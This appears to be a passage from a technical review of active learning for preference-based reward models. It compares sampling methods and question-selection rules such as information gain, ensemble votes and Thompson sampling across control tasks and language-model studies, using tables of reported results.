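*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment* (Clarke, 2019), an Oxford master's thesis, investigated why these results were mixed. The main test was CartPole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, with a simulated labeller that made no mistakes. Clarke tried four rules with an ensemble of five: information gain, predictive entropy, the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities, and the variation ratio (one minus the probability of the more likely answer). None needed significantly fewer labels than random selection, and information gain with dropout did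 no better.

To check whether the scores were useful at all, Clarke filled half the candidate pool with copies of one pair. Random selection wasted questions on the copies and needed more labels, while selection by information gain was hardly affected. The scores therefore contained some useful information, although this made no difference on the ordinary task.

Clarke's explanation is that CartPole is too easy. About 30 labels were enough to solve it, and a model trained on so few gives poor uncertainty estimates. By the time the ensemble's estimates were good enough to identify useful questions, the learner needed hardly any more labels.

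The result was different on a harder task, in which an agent moved around a small grid with one goal cell and one lava cell. When the agent moved at random, about 95% of its clips earned no reward and about 1% reached the goal, so roughly nine in ten randomly drawn pairs compared two clips with the same reward. Choosing pairs by information gain or by standard deviation took fewer labels than random selection. On an easier grid, where 17% of clips reached the goal, random selection was enough, although Clarke ran that comparison only once.

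The variation ratio did significantly worse than the standard deviation on the lava grid, which surprised Clarke. But when a question has two possible answers, the variation ratio ranks questions exactly as predictive entropy does, so it probably chose many questions whose options were tied. The test used only three random seeds, so chance may also have contributed.

### Two samplers and two rules

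Shin and colleagues tested two ways of estimating uncertainty in the learned reward, ensembles and dropout, with each of two ways of choosing questions, vote disagreement and information gain. They used D4RL, a public collection of recorded behaviour, and trained the final agents by offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings without further trial and error.

They first checked whether the reward affected the agent's performance. On one set of recordings of a hopping robot, an agent trained on the true reward earned 1,152 points, and one trained on a constant reward earned 1,193. Offline methods stay close to the recorded actions, so good recordings can produce a good agent whatever the reward model has learned. Comparing acquisition rules on such a task would mostly measure the quality of the recordings.

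They therefore based their main comparison on five tasks where trivial rewards lowered performance by at least 20% on their measure. The drop for the running robot was exactly 20%. An earlier version of the study, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), set the threshold at 25%.

The ensemble had seven members and the dropout network made 30 passes. The labeller made no mistakes, and each result is the average of three runs. The learner asked only ten questions in the small maze and 15 in the larger one, but 200 about the running robot. In the table, 100 is the performance of an agent trained on the true reward and 0 that of an agent that acts at random:

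| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, votes | Ensemble, information | Dropout, votes | Dropout, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze (Maze2D-Umaze) | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 88.0 | 61.3 |
| Larger maze (Maze2D-Medium) | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 52.6 | 44.4 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah-Random) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 84.4 | 91.7 |
| Merging traffic (Flow-Merge) | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 86.2 | 84.2 |
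| Kitchen robot (Kitchen-Complete) | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 48.5 | 65.4 |

Counting ensemble votes gave the best result on three of the five tasks, and Shin and colleagues recommend it. In their table, it scored 21 points lower than random questions on merging traffic, although they write that it beat random questions on all five tasks. Dropout did worse than random questions in nine of its ten results.

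The ranking of the two rules depends on the kitchen robot task. Averaged over all five tasks, the ensemble scores 102.3 with information gain and 97.5 with votes, compared with 87.1 for random questions. Without the kitchen robot, information gain drops from first place to last, with an average of 88.2, compared with 95.7 for votes and 89.0 for random questions.

The kitchen result depends on how one averages the three runs. Shin and colleagues also report the interquartile mean, which gives the middle run two thirds of the weight. Using this mean lowers the score for information gain on the kitchen task from 158.8 to 102.8 and raises the score for votes from 105.0 to 138.5. In the larger maze, it reduces the lead of votes over random questions from 14.8 points to 0.8.

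The table also has only one column for random questions, so at least one of the two samplers has no random baseline with the same reward model. Some of the differences may therefore come from the reward model and not from the questions. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the ensemble when they switched to random questions.

The number of random questions at the start also mattered. For the running robot, votes beat random selection by more when the learner began with 50 random pairs than when it began with 25 or 100. Shin and colleagues suggest that 25 answers are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are enough to learn the reward without further help. This matches Clarke's explanation for CartPole.

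Shin and colleagues also used the ensemble rule to teach behaviour that no recording showed in full, such as endless counter-clockwise laps of an open maze. They did not compare these results with those from random questions, so the results are better evidence for learning from recordings than for using the ensemble rule to choose questions.

### Better predictions without better agents

Shin and colleagues also tested how often each reward model predicted the labeller's choice on new pairs. These are the accuracies after ten rounds of questions:

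| Task | Random questions | Ensemble, votes | Ensemble, information | Dropout, votes | Dropout, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 0.867 | 0.916 | 0.862 | 0.893 | 0.755 |
| Larger maze | 0.686 | 0.783 | 0.824 | 0.795 | 0.756 |
| Running robot | 0.873 | 0.942 | 0.944 | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| Merging traffic | 0.841 | 0.881 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.893 |
| Kitchen robot | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.990 | 0.986 |

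Choosing the questions looks much better here. It beat random selection in 18 of 20 comparisons. Dropout beat random selection in nine of its ten comparisons, although its agents had nearly always been worse.

The larger maze and merging traffic allow the fairest comparison between the tables, because the agents there also used the reward models from round ten. In the maze, information gain raised the ensemble's accuracy from 0.686 to 0.824, but the agent scored no higher than with random questions. In traffic, the agent performed best with random questions, even though they produced the least accurate reward model.

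Chance could explain part of this, because there were only three runs. Accuracy also weights every recorded pair equally, while the agent depends most on the predictions for the behaviour that seems best.

The method that trains the agent matters too. The results so far come from advantage-weighted regression, which imitates the recorded actions and gives more weight to those that led to more reward than expected. Shin and colleagues repeated the test with conservative Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and marks down actions that rarely occur in the recordings:

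| Task, with conservative Q-learning | Random questions | Ensemble, votes | Ensemble, information | Dropout, votes | Dropout, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 87.0 | 54.8 | 100.4 | 102.3 | 95.2 |
| Larger maze | 41.1 | 33.1 | 115.4 | 1.6 | 34.5 |

Ensemble votes had performed best in both mazes before, but now did worse than random questions in both. Information gain with the same kind of ensemble beat votes by 46 points in one maze and 82 in the other. Shin and colleagues conclude that dropout works better than ensembles with this method, the opposite of their main result, and suspect that the choice of questions and the training of the agent interact in a complex way. The larger maze is an exception to this conclusion about dropout, since dropout with votes scored barely above an agent that acts at random.

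### Six people and 600 answers

In a small test with real people, no rule for choosing questions was clearly better than the others. Six participants each compared 100 random pairs for the larger maze first, because retraining the ensemble between questions would have kept them waiting. The learner then selected 15 of each person's answers.

Scores are on the task's original scale, where an agent trained on the true reward gets 134.6. Random selection averaged 119.8 over the six people, ensemble votes 117.3 and ensemble information gain 116.8. Dropout averaged 105.8 with votes and 109.6 with information gain. When the learner selected 15 answers from all 600 together, random selection scored 122.5 and ensemble votes 122.6. Shin and colleagues describe votes as the best method in this test, but its lead of 0.1 over random selection is too small to count as a difference.

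They attribute this to the size of the pool. A set of 100 random pairs may contain few unusually good questions, while the full recordings contain far more pairs. The larger pool did improve selection by votes by 5.3 points, compared with 2.7 for random selection. But it also mixed the answers of six people, and the result comes from a single pooled dataset.

### Five samplers with noisy answers

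Zhou and Biyik ran a larger comparison, with 12 sets of recordings and 12 random seeds. The tasks included running and walking with simulated robots, twirling a pen with a robotic hand, and navigating mazes. After eight initial answers, the learner selected 60 questions, one at a time.

The labeller followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 7 on normalised returns, so it answered wrongly 33% of the time when two clips' returns differed by 0.1 and 3% of the time when they differed by 0.5. Overall, between 5% and 15% of the labels were wrong, depending on the task.

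Zhou and Biyik scored each reward model by its log-likelihood on 3,000 test questions, which is the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. They then took the normalised area under the curve as answers accumulated, so a method that learned early scored higher than one that caught up at the end. Each sampler had its own baseline with random questions. The table shows how much information gain raised this score:

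| Sampler | Gain over random questions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Last-layer Markov chain | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Subspace filter (PreferenceEKF) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Choosing questions by information gain helped the ensemble by far the most and did not help dropout. In an appendix, Zhou and Biyik write that it improved all five samplers, but their tests do not support this claim for dropout and leave it doubtful for the filter.

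The filter was the best method overall, even though choosing questions raised its score by only 0.01. With chosen questions, it scored 0.05 higher than the ensemble, which suggests that the filter with random questions was still about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with chosen ones. On these tasks, switching to a better sampler improved scores more than asking better questions did.

The filter had part of its lead from the start. After the eight initial answers, it often predicted much better than the other methods, perhaps because it had not overfitted them. It also stayed ahead when Zhou and Biyik removed the initial answers. Because the filter already predicted well at the start, it had less to gain from well-chosen questions than the ensemble did.

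The ensemble also needs thorough retraining after each answer. When Zhou and Biyik cut the number of training steps to match the filter's computing budget, the ensemble, dropout and the Laplace approximation all failed to learn the preferences. Training an ensemble less between questions to save time could lose far more than the 0.12 gained by choosing the questions.

Results with other data were less encouraging. When the labels came from crowd workers, none of the five samplers predicted them well or benefited from choosing the questions. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the workers had different preferences, which a single reward function cannot represent. In three tasks with camera images, where the learner started with 150 answers, the benefit of choosing questions varied by task.

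Better predictions also did not lead to better agents. Zhou and Biyik trained agents on the learned rewards with implicit Q-learning, another offline method, and all the reward models led to similar returns, whether the learner had chosen its questions or asked them at random. Agents trained on the true reward had about the same returns or slightly higher ones. Some of the recordings showed skilled behaviour, which an offline method can largely copy, so this test may not have been able to show differences between the reward models.

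### How many samples are enough?

Both studies varied the number of posterior samples, but neither experiment isolates its effect on the choice of questions.

Shin and colleagues used recordings of the hopping robot. With information gain, changing the number of ensemble members or dropout passes made little difference. With votes, the agent's return was 1,025 for three ensemble members, 1,116 for seven and 1,100 for 14. It was 1,034 for 15 dropout passes, 1,054 for 30 and 1,062 for 60.

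The low result for three members makes sense, because three votes allow only two possible scores, while seven allow four. But on this same task, an agent with a constant reward had a return of 1,193, higher than any of these ensembles produced. The returns are therefore weak evidence of which reward model was better, and the mazes would have been a more sensitive test.

Zhou and Biyik instead measured the final log-likelihood on test questions, where predicting 50/50 every time would score −0.69. They used three random seeds, and the learner chose its own questions throughout:

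| Samples | Subspace filter | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.220 | −0.518 | −0.774 |
| 30 | −0.267 | −0.462 | −0.704 |
| 75 | −0.279 | −0.477 | −0.680 |
| 100 | −0.255 | −0.308 | −0.721 |
| 150 | −0.223 | −0.368 | −0.629 |

The filter did as well with five samples as with 150. Dropout stayed close to chance at every size, so a shortage of masks does not explain its poor performance. The ensemble's performance changed little between 5 and 75 members but was clearly better with 100 or more. The typical probability it gave to the correct label then rose from about 0.60 to between 0.69 and 0.73.

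The larger ensembles may not have asked better questions, though. Their members also make the final predictions, and averaging more members reduces the penalty when one is confidently wrong. A comparison with equally large ensembles that asked random questions would separate the two effects, but the scaling results include only learners that chose their questions.

The filter's larger number of samples does not explain its lead. It used 100 samples in the main comparison, while the ensemble used five, but it still came first when Zhou and Biyik gave every method five.

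### Votes or information gain?

The two studies seem to disagree about the best rule for choosing questions. Shin and colleagues recommend ensemble votes, while Zhou and Biyik found that information gain did best, followed by votes and then predictive entropy. The filter and the last-layer Markov chain did no better with votes or entropy than with random questions.

Noise in the answers could explain this, though that is an inference from the theory that neither study tested. Counting votes loses nothing when answers contain no noise. Information gain values query A from the earlier tables, a near coin toss, at only 0.007 bits. But Shin and colleagues' labeller always picked the higher return, so its answer would show which ensemble members had the order right and would be worth 0.971 bits. Unlike vote counting, information gain steered their learner away from such close pairs.

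Zhou and Biyik's labeller made most of its mistakes on close pairs, so avoiding those pairs made sense. This is also consistent with the poor result for predictive entropy, since that rule tends to select near ties.

Other results fit the explanation less well. Shin and colleagues still used noise-free labels when they switched to conservative Q-learning, but information gain then beat votes in both mazes. Their accuracy figures are also mixed, with votes ahead on three tasks and information gain on two. Clarke also used a labeller that never made mistakes, and found no significant difference between the rules on CartPole.

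Zhou and Biyik's ranking also has a weakness, because the filter's poor average with votes came largely from two of the 12 tasks (one of the pen-twirling datasets and a large maze). Their significance tests cover only information gain, so they do not show how reliable the order of the three rules is. The filter used 100 samples, so coarse vote counts do not explain its poor average.

The studies also differ in much more than noise:

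| | Shin and colleagues | Zhou and Biyik |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | none | 5–15% |
| Posterior samples | 7 members or 30 dropout passes | 5 members, or 100 samples for other methods |
| Hidden layers in the reward model | five, with 512 to 32 units | two, with 64 units each |
| Questions per round | 1 in the mazes, 10 for the running robot | 1 |
| Main measure | the trained agent's return | log-likelihood on test questions |
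| Runs per task | 3 | 12 |

The choice of evaluation measure could matter as much as the noise. A model's log-likelihood depends on whether it has the right degree of confidence, which in turn depends on the scale of its rewards. Information gain favours questions that help to settle this scale, while votes do not take it into account. Zhou and Biyik's use of log-likelihood might therefore give information gain an advantage even if their labeller made no mistakes. Accuracy does not depend on the scale, and the two rules scored about equally on it in Shin and colleagues' tests.

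Even the difference in noise is not entirely certain, because Zhou and Biyik's appendix on human labels says their simulated labeller always prefers the higher return, which contradicts their main text and the settings they list. To test directly whether noise is the explanation, one could run the same learner on the same tasks with several values of β for the labeller, and measure both log-likelihood and accuracy. If it is, votes should do best on both measures when the labeller makes no mistakes, and do worse relative to the other methods as it makes more.

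## Experiments with language reward models

In language tasks, the labels come from people or from another, usually larger, model that stands in for a person, because there is no hidden true reward that researchers can use to answer questions and grade the result. Gleave and Irving (2022) used people's answers and found that choosing questions with an ensemble gave no benefit.

### A contest with no winner

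The reward model had 417 million parameters, and the learner could request 4,096 labels from a training set of 92,858 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. For each label, it drew 16 comparisons at random and selected the one with the highest score.

Gleave and Irving tested three selection rules against random choice. Uncertainty sampling chose the comparison whose predicted probability was closest to 50%. The variance rule chose the one with the highest probability variance across the ensemble. Thompson sampling picked one ensemble member at random and chose the comparison to which that member gave the highest reward. None was significantly better than random choice on Reddit posts or news articles, after either 1,024 or 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving repeated the training with five random seeds.

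No rule for choosing comparisons had much room to show an advantage. Even with the whole training set, the 417-million-parameter model agreed with people on only 61.8% of the test comparisons, about 12 points better than chance. The 95% confidence interval was three points either way, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest reduction in the number of labels needed.

Gleave and Irving suspect that uncertainty sampling failed because the noise in people's answers varied widely between comparisons and was often much larger than the epistemic uncertainty. The variance rule should have avoided this problem. They did not test information gain, but it would probably have selected mostly the same questions. If most predictions lie between 0.3 and 0.7, the divisor $2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})$ that converts variance into information stays between 0.42 and 0.5, so the variance rule and information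 gain rank questions almost identically.

### Was the ensemble to blame?

The ensemble's uncertainty estimates may have been poor, the rules may have used good estimates badly, or the comparisons may all have been about equally useful. To check the estimates, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human answers and treated it as an oracle, a labeller whose answer probabilities are known exactly. They drew new labels from these probabilities and trained ensembles on some of them. They then measured the ensemble's true error on each comparison, defined as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between its prediction and the oracle's, and checked whether this error was larger where the members disagreed more.

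Variance was weakly related to error. Their rank correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42, so variance explained at most about 13% of the differences in error. Larger models did slightly better. Giving each member its own sample of the data may have helped a little, but the difference was not significant.

Gleave and Irving conclude that poor uncertainty estimates were largely responsible, and suggest that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. Judging from the trend, they think an ensemble of thousands might be good enough.

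However, a correlation of 0.36 is better than it looks, because even perfect uncertainty estimates would not give a correlation of 1. An uncertainty estimate gives the likely size of an error, but the actual size depends partly on chance. Suppose an ensemble's errors are normally distributed, and it gives their exact variance, which typically lies within a factor of 2.7 of its median. The rank correlation between variance and squared error would then be only about 0.45. A variance calculated from three members is also very imprecise, which could explain some of the improvement with 42 members.

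The oracle test also leaves the other two explanations open. It measures whether the ensemble is wrong where it is uncertain, but labelling a badly predicted comparison may do little to improve other predictions. In Paplhám and colleagues' image experiments, choosing the labels with the highest true regret was sometimes worse than choosing at random. The other explanation is that the comparisons were equally useful. To test this, Gleave and Irving suggest estimating an upper bound by repeatedly picking the labels that most improve accuracy on held-out data. BAL-PM, which adds a bonus for unfamiliar prompts, later needed a third fewer labels than random choice on the same Reddit data, which makes this explanation less likely.

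### Choosing among new replies

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, reported a large reduction in the number of comparisons needed. For each prompt, Gemini Nano, a Google model small enough to run on a phone, wrote 100 replies, and the learner chose two of them to compare rather than picking from existing comparisons.

The reward model was an epistemic neural network, which takes an extra input $z$ that selects one of many plausible reward functions. Here it was an ensemble of ten small networks, or heads, and $z$ was the index of the head. Each head had two hidden layers of 128 units and took Gemini Nano's internal representation of a reply as input. Gemini Nano's weights stayed frozen. To keep the heads different, training penalised each one for moving away from its own random starting weights, much as Osband and colleagues recommend.

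The best rule was double Thompson sampling:

1. Draw one head at random and take its favourite among the 100 replies.
2. Draw a head again and take its favourite.
3. If both favourites are the same reply, repeat step 2. After 30 failed attempts, pick the other reply at random.

The labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on human preferences. It sampled its answers from Bradley-Terry probabilities, and when asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average. For a question with that rate of agreement, the more likely answer has a probability of about 0.75, so the response contains 0.82 bits of noise and at most 0.18 bits of information.

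Dwaracherla and colleagues tested a reward model by having it choose the best of 100 new replies to each of 2,048 prompts. The rater then compared each choice with an ordinary reply from Gemini Nano. For its training questions, the baseline learner always paired two ordinary replies. Double Thompson sampling needed only about a tenth as many labels to match the baseline's performance at 30,000 labels.

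Part of this saving could come from comparing better replies. A reward model that must find the best of 100 replies benefits from training on good ones, and the baseline rarely compared two good replies. To control for this, another learner used a single reward model to favour replies with high predicted reward. Double Thompson sampling beat it by a wide margin, so the ensemble's uncertainty also helped.

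The ensemble won even though, after 40,000 questions, its loss on single answers was about the same as a single model's. Its loss on joint predictions of several answers was much lower. Suppose two questions both offer a short reply and a long one, and the learner does not know which the rater prefers. A single model that predicts 50% for each question gives "short both times" a probability of 25%. An ensemble in which half the members firmly favour short replies and half firmly favour long ones gives it nearly 50%, so the ensemble, unlike the single model, represents how one answer would settle both questions.

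Dwaracherla and colleagues also tested a rule called infomax, which selects the pair with the highest probability variance. It did very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, perhaps because it kept selecting replies already known to be poor. The earlier delivery robot example shows how this can happen. With the robot's four samples, the probability variance is 0.23 for "door or kitchen?" and 0.05 for "fast run or careful run?", so infomax selects the useless question about where to leave the coffee. Double Thompson sampling always selects the question about the runs, because neither the door nor the kitchen scores highest in any sample.

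### A larger test with a model that keeps learning

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), from the same group at Google DeepMind, later scaled up the experiment and also trained the language model. They used a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model with an ensemble of 100 heads. The heads used Osband and colleagues' prior functions and together added less than 5% to the model's parameters. For each prompt, the current language model generated 16 replies, and the learner queried the pair with the highest probability variance. Both the reward model and the language model were updated after every 64 answers.

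This system used fewer than 20,000 labels to match one that used 200,000. The comparison system worked offline, collecting all its labels on replies from the original language model before any training. A simulated rater based on Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the labels and judged the final replies to 1,000 new prompts.

The tenfold saving in labels comes from the whole system, and choosing informative pairs is only one part of it. The system updates the language model continuously, so the questions concern replies the model would give now. It also adds a small positive constant to the training signal, which prevented the collapse in performance seen in earlier systems of this kind. Asghari and colleagues tested a version with these features that compared two of the 16 replies at random. It did much better than offline training, and choosing pairs by variance improved it further, but they do not report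 how many labels the choice of pairs saved by itself. They predict a thousandfold saving at one million labels by extrapolating curves fitted to at most 200,000.

They chose the variance rule even though it had performed worse than double Thompson sampling two years earlier. One likely reason is that the language model now improves during the experiment. As it stops writing poor replies, a rule that doesn't account for quality wastes fewer questions on them.

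The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", two replies to a question about whether a comment about water in food was positive or negative. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral." These scores came from heads that had not yet been trained on any labels. Untrained heads give similar rewards to texts with similar internal representations, so at the start the variance mostly measures how different two replies are. Choosing high-variance pairs is still useful at this stage because it avoids collecting labels for comparisons between paraphrases.

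### Classical experimental design

An ensemble is not the only way to estimate what an answer would teach. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, train one reward model and apply a criterion from statistics to its last layer. Write $\Delta_i$ for the difference between the last-layer features of the two replies in pair *i*, and $p_i$ for the predicted probability that the first one wins. The Fisher information of a batch, which measures how precisely its answers would determine the last-layer weights, is the matrix

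$$F = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top$$

D-optimal design picks the batch whose information matrix has the largest determinant. A pair contributes more when its outcome is uncertain and its replies differ in their features. A second version adds the information from earlier answers, $F_{\text{past}}$, before taking the determinant.

Shen and colleagues point out that this second version is closely related to BALD, and the connection is easy to see for a single pair. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

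$$1 + p(1-p)\,\Delta^\top F_{\text{past}}^{-1}\Delta$$

If the posterior over the last-layer weights is a Gaussian with covariance $F_{\text{past}}^{-1}$, then $\Delta^\top F_{\text{past}}^{-1}\Delta$ is the variance of the logit. The entropy of a Gaussian falls by half the logarithm of this factor, which for small values is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{logit})\ \text{nats}$$

This is the approximation to information gain derived earlier from the spread of an ensemble's predictions. Here the learner computes it from one network with some matrix algebra, provided that the features stay fixed and the Gaussian approximation holds.

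Finding the batch with the largest determinant is intractable, so Shen and colleagues start with every candidate included and calculate how quickly the determinant would fall as each pair's weight was reduced. They keep the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but they do not compare the chosen pairs with each other, so two copies of an unusual pair would get the same score and could both enter the batch.

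The experiments compared eight selection methods on replies from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. Each reward model was a small network on top of the language model's representations, with three hidden layers of 64 units. Another reward model supplied the labels. In each round, each method selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from a pool of about 20,000. Both D-optimal versions did better than the alternatives, which included entropy, BatchBALD and the largest predicted difference in reward. Reward models trained on their selections ranked 500 replies to each test prompt more accurately and picked better replies, and the results varied less across five random seeds. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining improved the D-optimal results.

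BatchBALD's poor results may be due to the $\log_2 M$ limit described earlier, which with 100 posterior samples allows only 0.053 bits per question in a batch of 125. The determinant has no such limit and can keep growing as long as new pairs add information about any of the last-layer weights.

Shen and colleagues also let the learner compare replies to different prompts, and every method improved, the entropy rule most. The formula for the Fisher information suggests why, since it depends on both $p(1-p)$ and the difference between the two replies' features. The entropy rule selects only for a large $p(1-p)$, so among replies to one prompt it often picks two that are nearly the same. Replies to different prompts usually have very different features, so the rule doesn't need to select for that difference. These comparisons make sense only if a person can judge, for example, whether an answer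 about cooking is better than an answer about tax law.

### Labels as training examples

*ActiveUltraFeedback*, by Melikidze and colleagues, builds a dataset of labelled pairs for training other models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, generated one reply each. An ensemble of 20 heads on a frozen reward model with four billion parameters helped to choose two replies per prompt, and a judge model with 235 billion parameters labelled the better one.

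Melikidze and colleagues used each resulting dataset to train a new reward model and to fine-tune a language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), starting from the same model with eight billion parameters. DPO makes preferred replies more likely and rejected ones less likely without a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on the average of four benchmarks for the language model and on RewardBench 2 for the reward model. Both scales run from 0 to 1.

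| Rule | Replies judged per prompt | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Fixed pair of models | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |

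Melikidze and colleagues propose two rules for choosing pairs of replies, both aimed at finding a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best reply under one random draw of the rewards with the worst reply under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the highest optimistic estimate of the probability that one reply beats the other. With either rule, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better language model than 60,000 random pairs did.

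This is almost the opposite of choosing for information. When the ensemble already predicts with certainty that one reply is far better, the answer adds no information about the reward. But DPO also uses the two replies to train the language model, one as a good example and the other as a bad one, and a larger contrast between them makes that training more effective. For example, the method in the last row of the table always pairs a reply from a model with 32 billion parameters with one from a model with 0.6 billion and assumes that the larger model's reply is better. It asks no preference questions, yet it produced the best language model and by far the worst reward model.

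The advantage for reward models is also less certain than it appears in the table. When Melikidze and colleagues reran their two rules with five random seeds, the reward model improved by an average of 0.277 with double reversed Thompson sampling and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the single result for random pairs. The language model improved by an average of 0.114 and 0.101, still more than twice the result for random pairs.

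InfoMax is the closest method here to an information rule, but it differs from the rule of the same name in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments. It uses the spread of the heads to calculate an interval for each reply's reward, combines the two intervals into one for the preference probability, and picks the pair with the widest result. This ignores how the two rewards vary together across heads, so a pair can have a wide interval even if each head gives the two replies equal rewards. A penalty during training reduces these shared shifts but does not remove them. InfoMax's poor result is therefore weak evidence against information gain, which the study did not test.

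Double Thompson sampling, the winner in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, did worse than random pairs on both measures. Melikidze and colleagues' version draws each reply's reward separately from its interval instead of taking all the rewards from one head. Dwaracherla and colleagues also had a different goal. They wanted a reward model that could find the best of 100 replies, and comparing likely winners helps train such a model. DPO learns little from two excellent replies, and Melikidze and colleagues confirmed that the rule had found high-quality replies with too little difference between them.

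### When large gaps do not help

*Random Is Hard to Beat* also used DPO and favoured large gaps, but found no consistent benefit. It tested models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on three tasks, with about 10,000 examples each. It first kept the prompts on which the language model's replies had the highest entropy, then took the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. The predictions came from a single model without dropout.

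With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a strong reward model as judge, this rule did not differ significantly from random choice. With GPT-5-mini as judge, the rule did worse. It also made each round of questions and training take about 20 times as long.

The source of the replies probably explains much of the difference from Melikidze and colleagues' results. All the replies to a prompt came from the language model being trained, so even the largest difference in quality between them may have been modest. A pool of 30 models, some a thousand times as large as others, produces replies that vary much more in quality.

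The selection rule did help prevent failures in one case. Training a two-billion-parameter Gemma model for harmlessness on random pairs lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9 points across runs because only some runs collapsed. With the selection rule, accuracy stayed almost unchanged. The benefit was much smaller for the other models tested, and the rule did not increase win rates.

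### Information gain with adapters

The benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues tests BALD itself on a language model, but with multiple-choice questions instead of preferences. An eight-billion-parameter model that can process images is given the graph of a function and must choose the matching formula from four options. Fine-tuning on the full training set raises its accuracy from 67% to 97%, so there is plenty to learn.

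The learner started with labels for ten random questions and added ten more per round. In each round, it used ten posterior samples to score 1,000 random candidate questions, then chose the ten questions with the highest information gain. The samples came from an approximation to the posterior over low-rank adapters, which varied between learners. Learners with a single adapter used predictive entropy instead of information gain.

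Every posterior approximation except Laplace gave better log-likelihoods than the single adapters. Samplawski and colleagues suspect that the Laplace approximation failed because there were too few labels to estimate the curvature well. ScalaBL, which places a Gaussian over only eight numbers for each adapted weight matrix, performed best. An ensemble of ten adapters also did well, although all its members shared a frozen base model. Ensembles that share a pretrained model can therefore still be useful, at least on a task that the model has not already mastered.

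The experiment changes the model and the selection rule together, so it does not show how much information gain contributed. Averaging ten posterior samples can improve log-likelihood even if the questions are random. In another of the benchmark's tests, which used fixed training sets instead of selecting questions, the Bayesian methods also did better than single adapters when data were scarce, but the difference disappeared as the training set grew. Separating the two effects would require running each posterior approximation with random questions.

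### Who answers, and what the learner can ask

The preference studies differ in who gives the labels and in how many pairs the learner can choose from:

| Study | Labels from | Choice of pairs | Result against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | people | 16 existing pairs per question | no significant difference |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | simulated rater | 4,950 pairs of new replies per prompt | about a tenth of the labels |
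| Asghari and colleagues | simulated rater | 120 pairs of new replies per prompt | better, but no separate figure |
| Melikidze and colleagues | judge model | 435 pairs of new replies per prompt | better language models with large gaps, worse with InfoMax |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | judge models | new replies from the model in training | no consistent difference |

A learner that can choose from thousands of new pairs is more likely to find an unusually informative one than a learner that sees 16 existing pairs. The simulated raters also make the first learner's task easier because they follow the Bradley-Terry model with a single reward function, as the learner assumes. Groups of people often don't fit that assumption. Melo and colleagues, who also used people's answers to existing pairs, found that information gain alone was no better than random choice on the Reddit data.

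These two advantages occur together in the experiments with the largest savings, so we cannot tell from the results which matters more. One test would have Gleave and Irving's oracle answer the questions in their original experiment, with the same 16 pairs to choose from each time. Any improvement over random choice would then have to come from the labeller. The opposite test would have people answer questions about pairs chosen from 100 new replies. Either test would need more than the usual five seeds to detect a modest saving. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* uses 50, which is practical because it trains only a small reward head each time.
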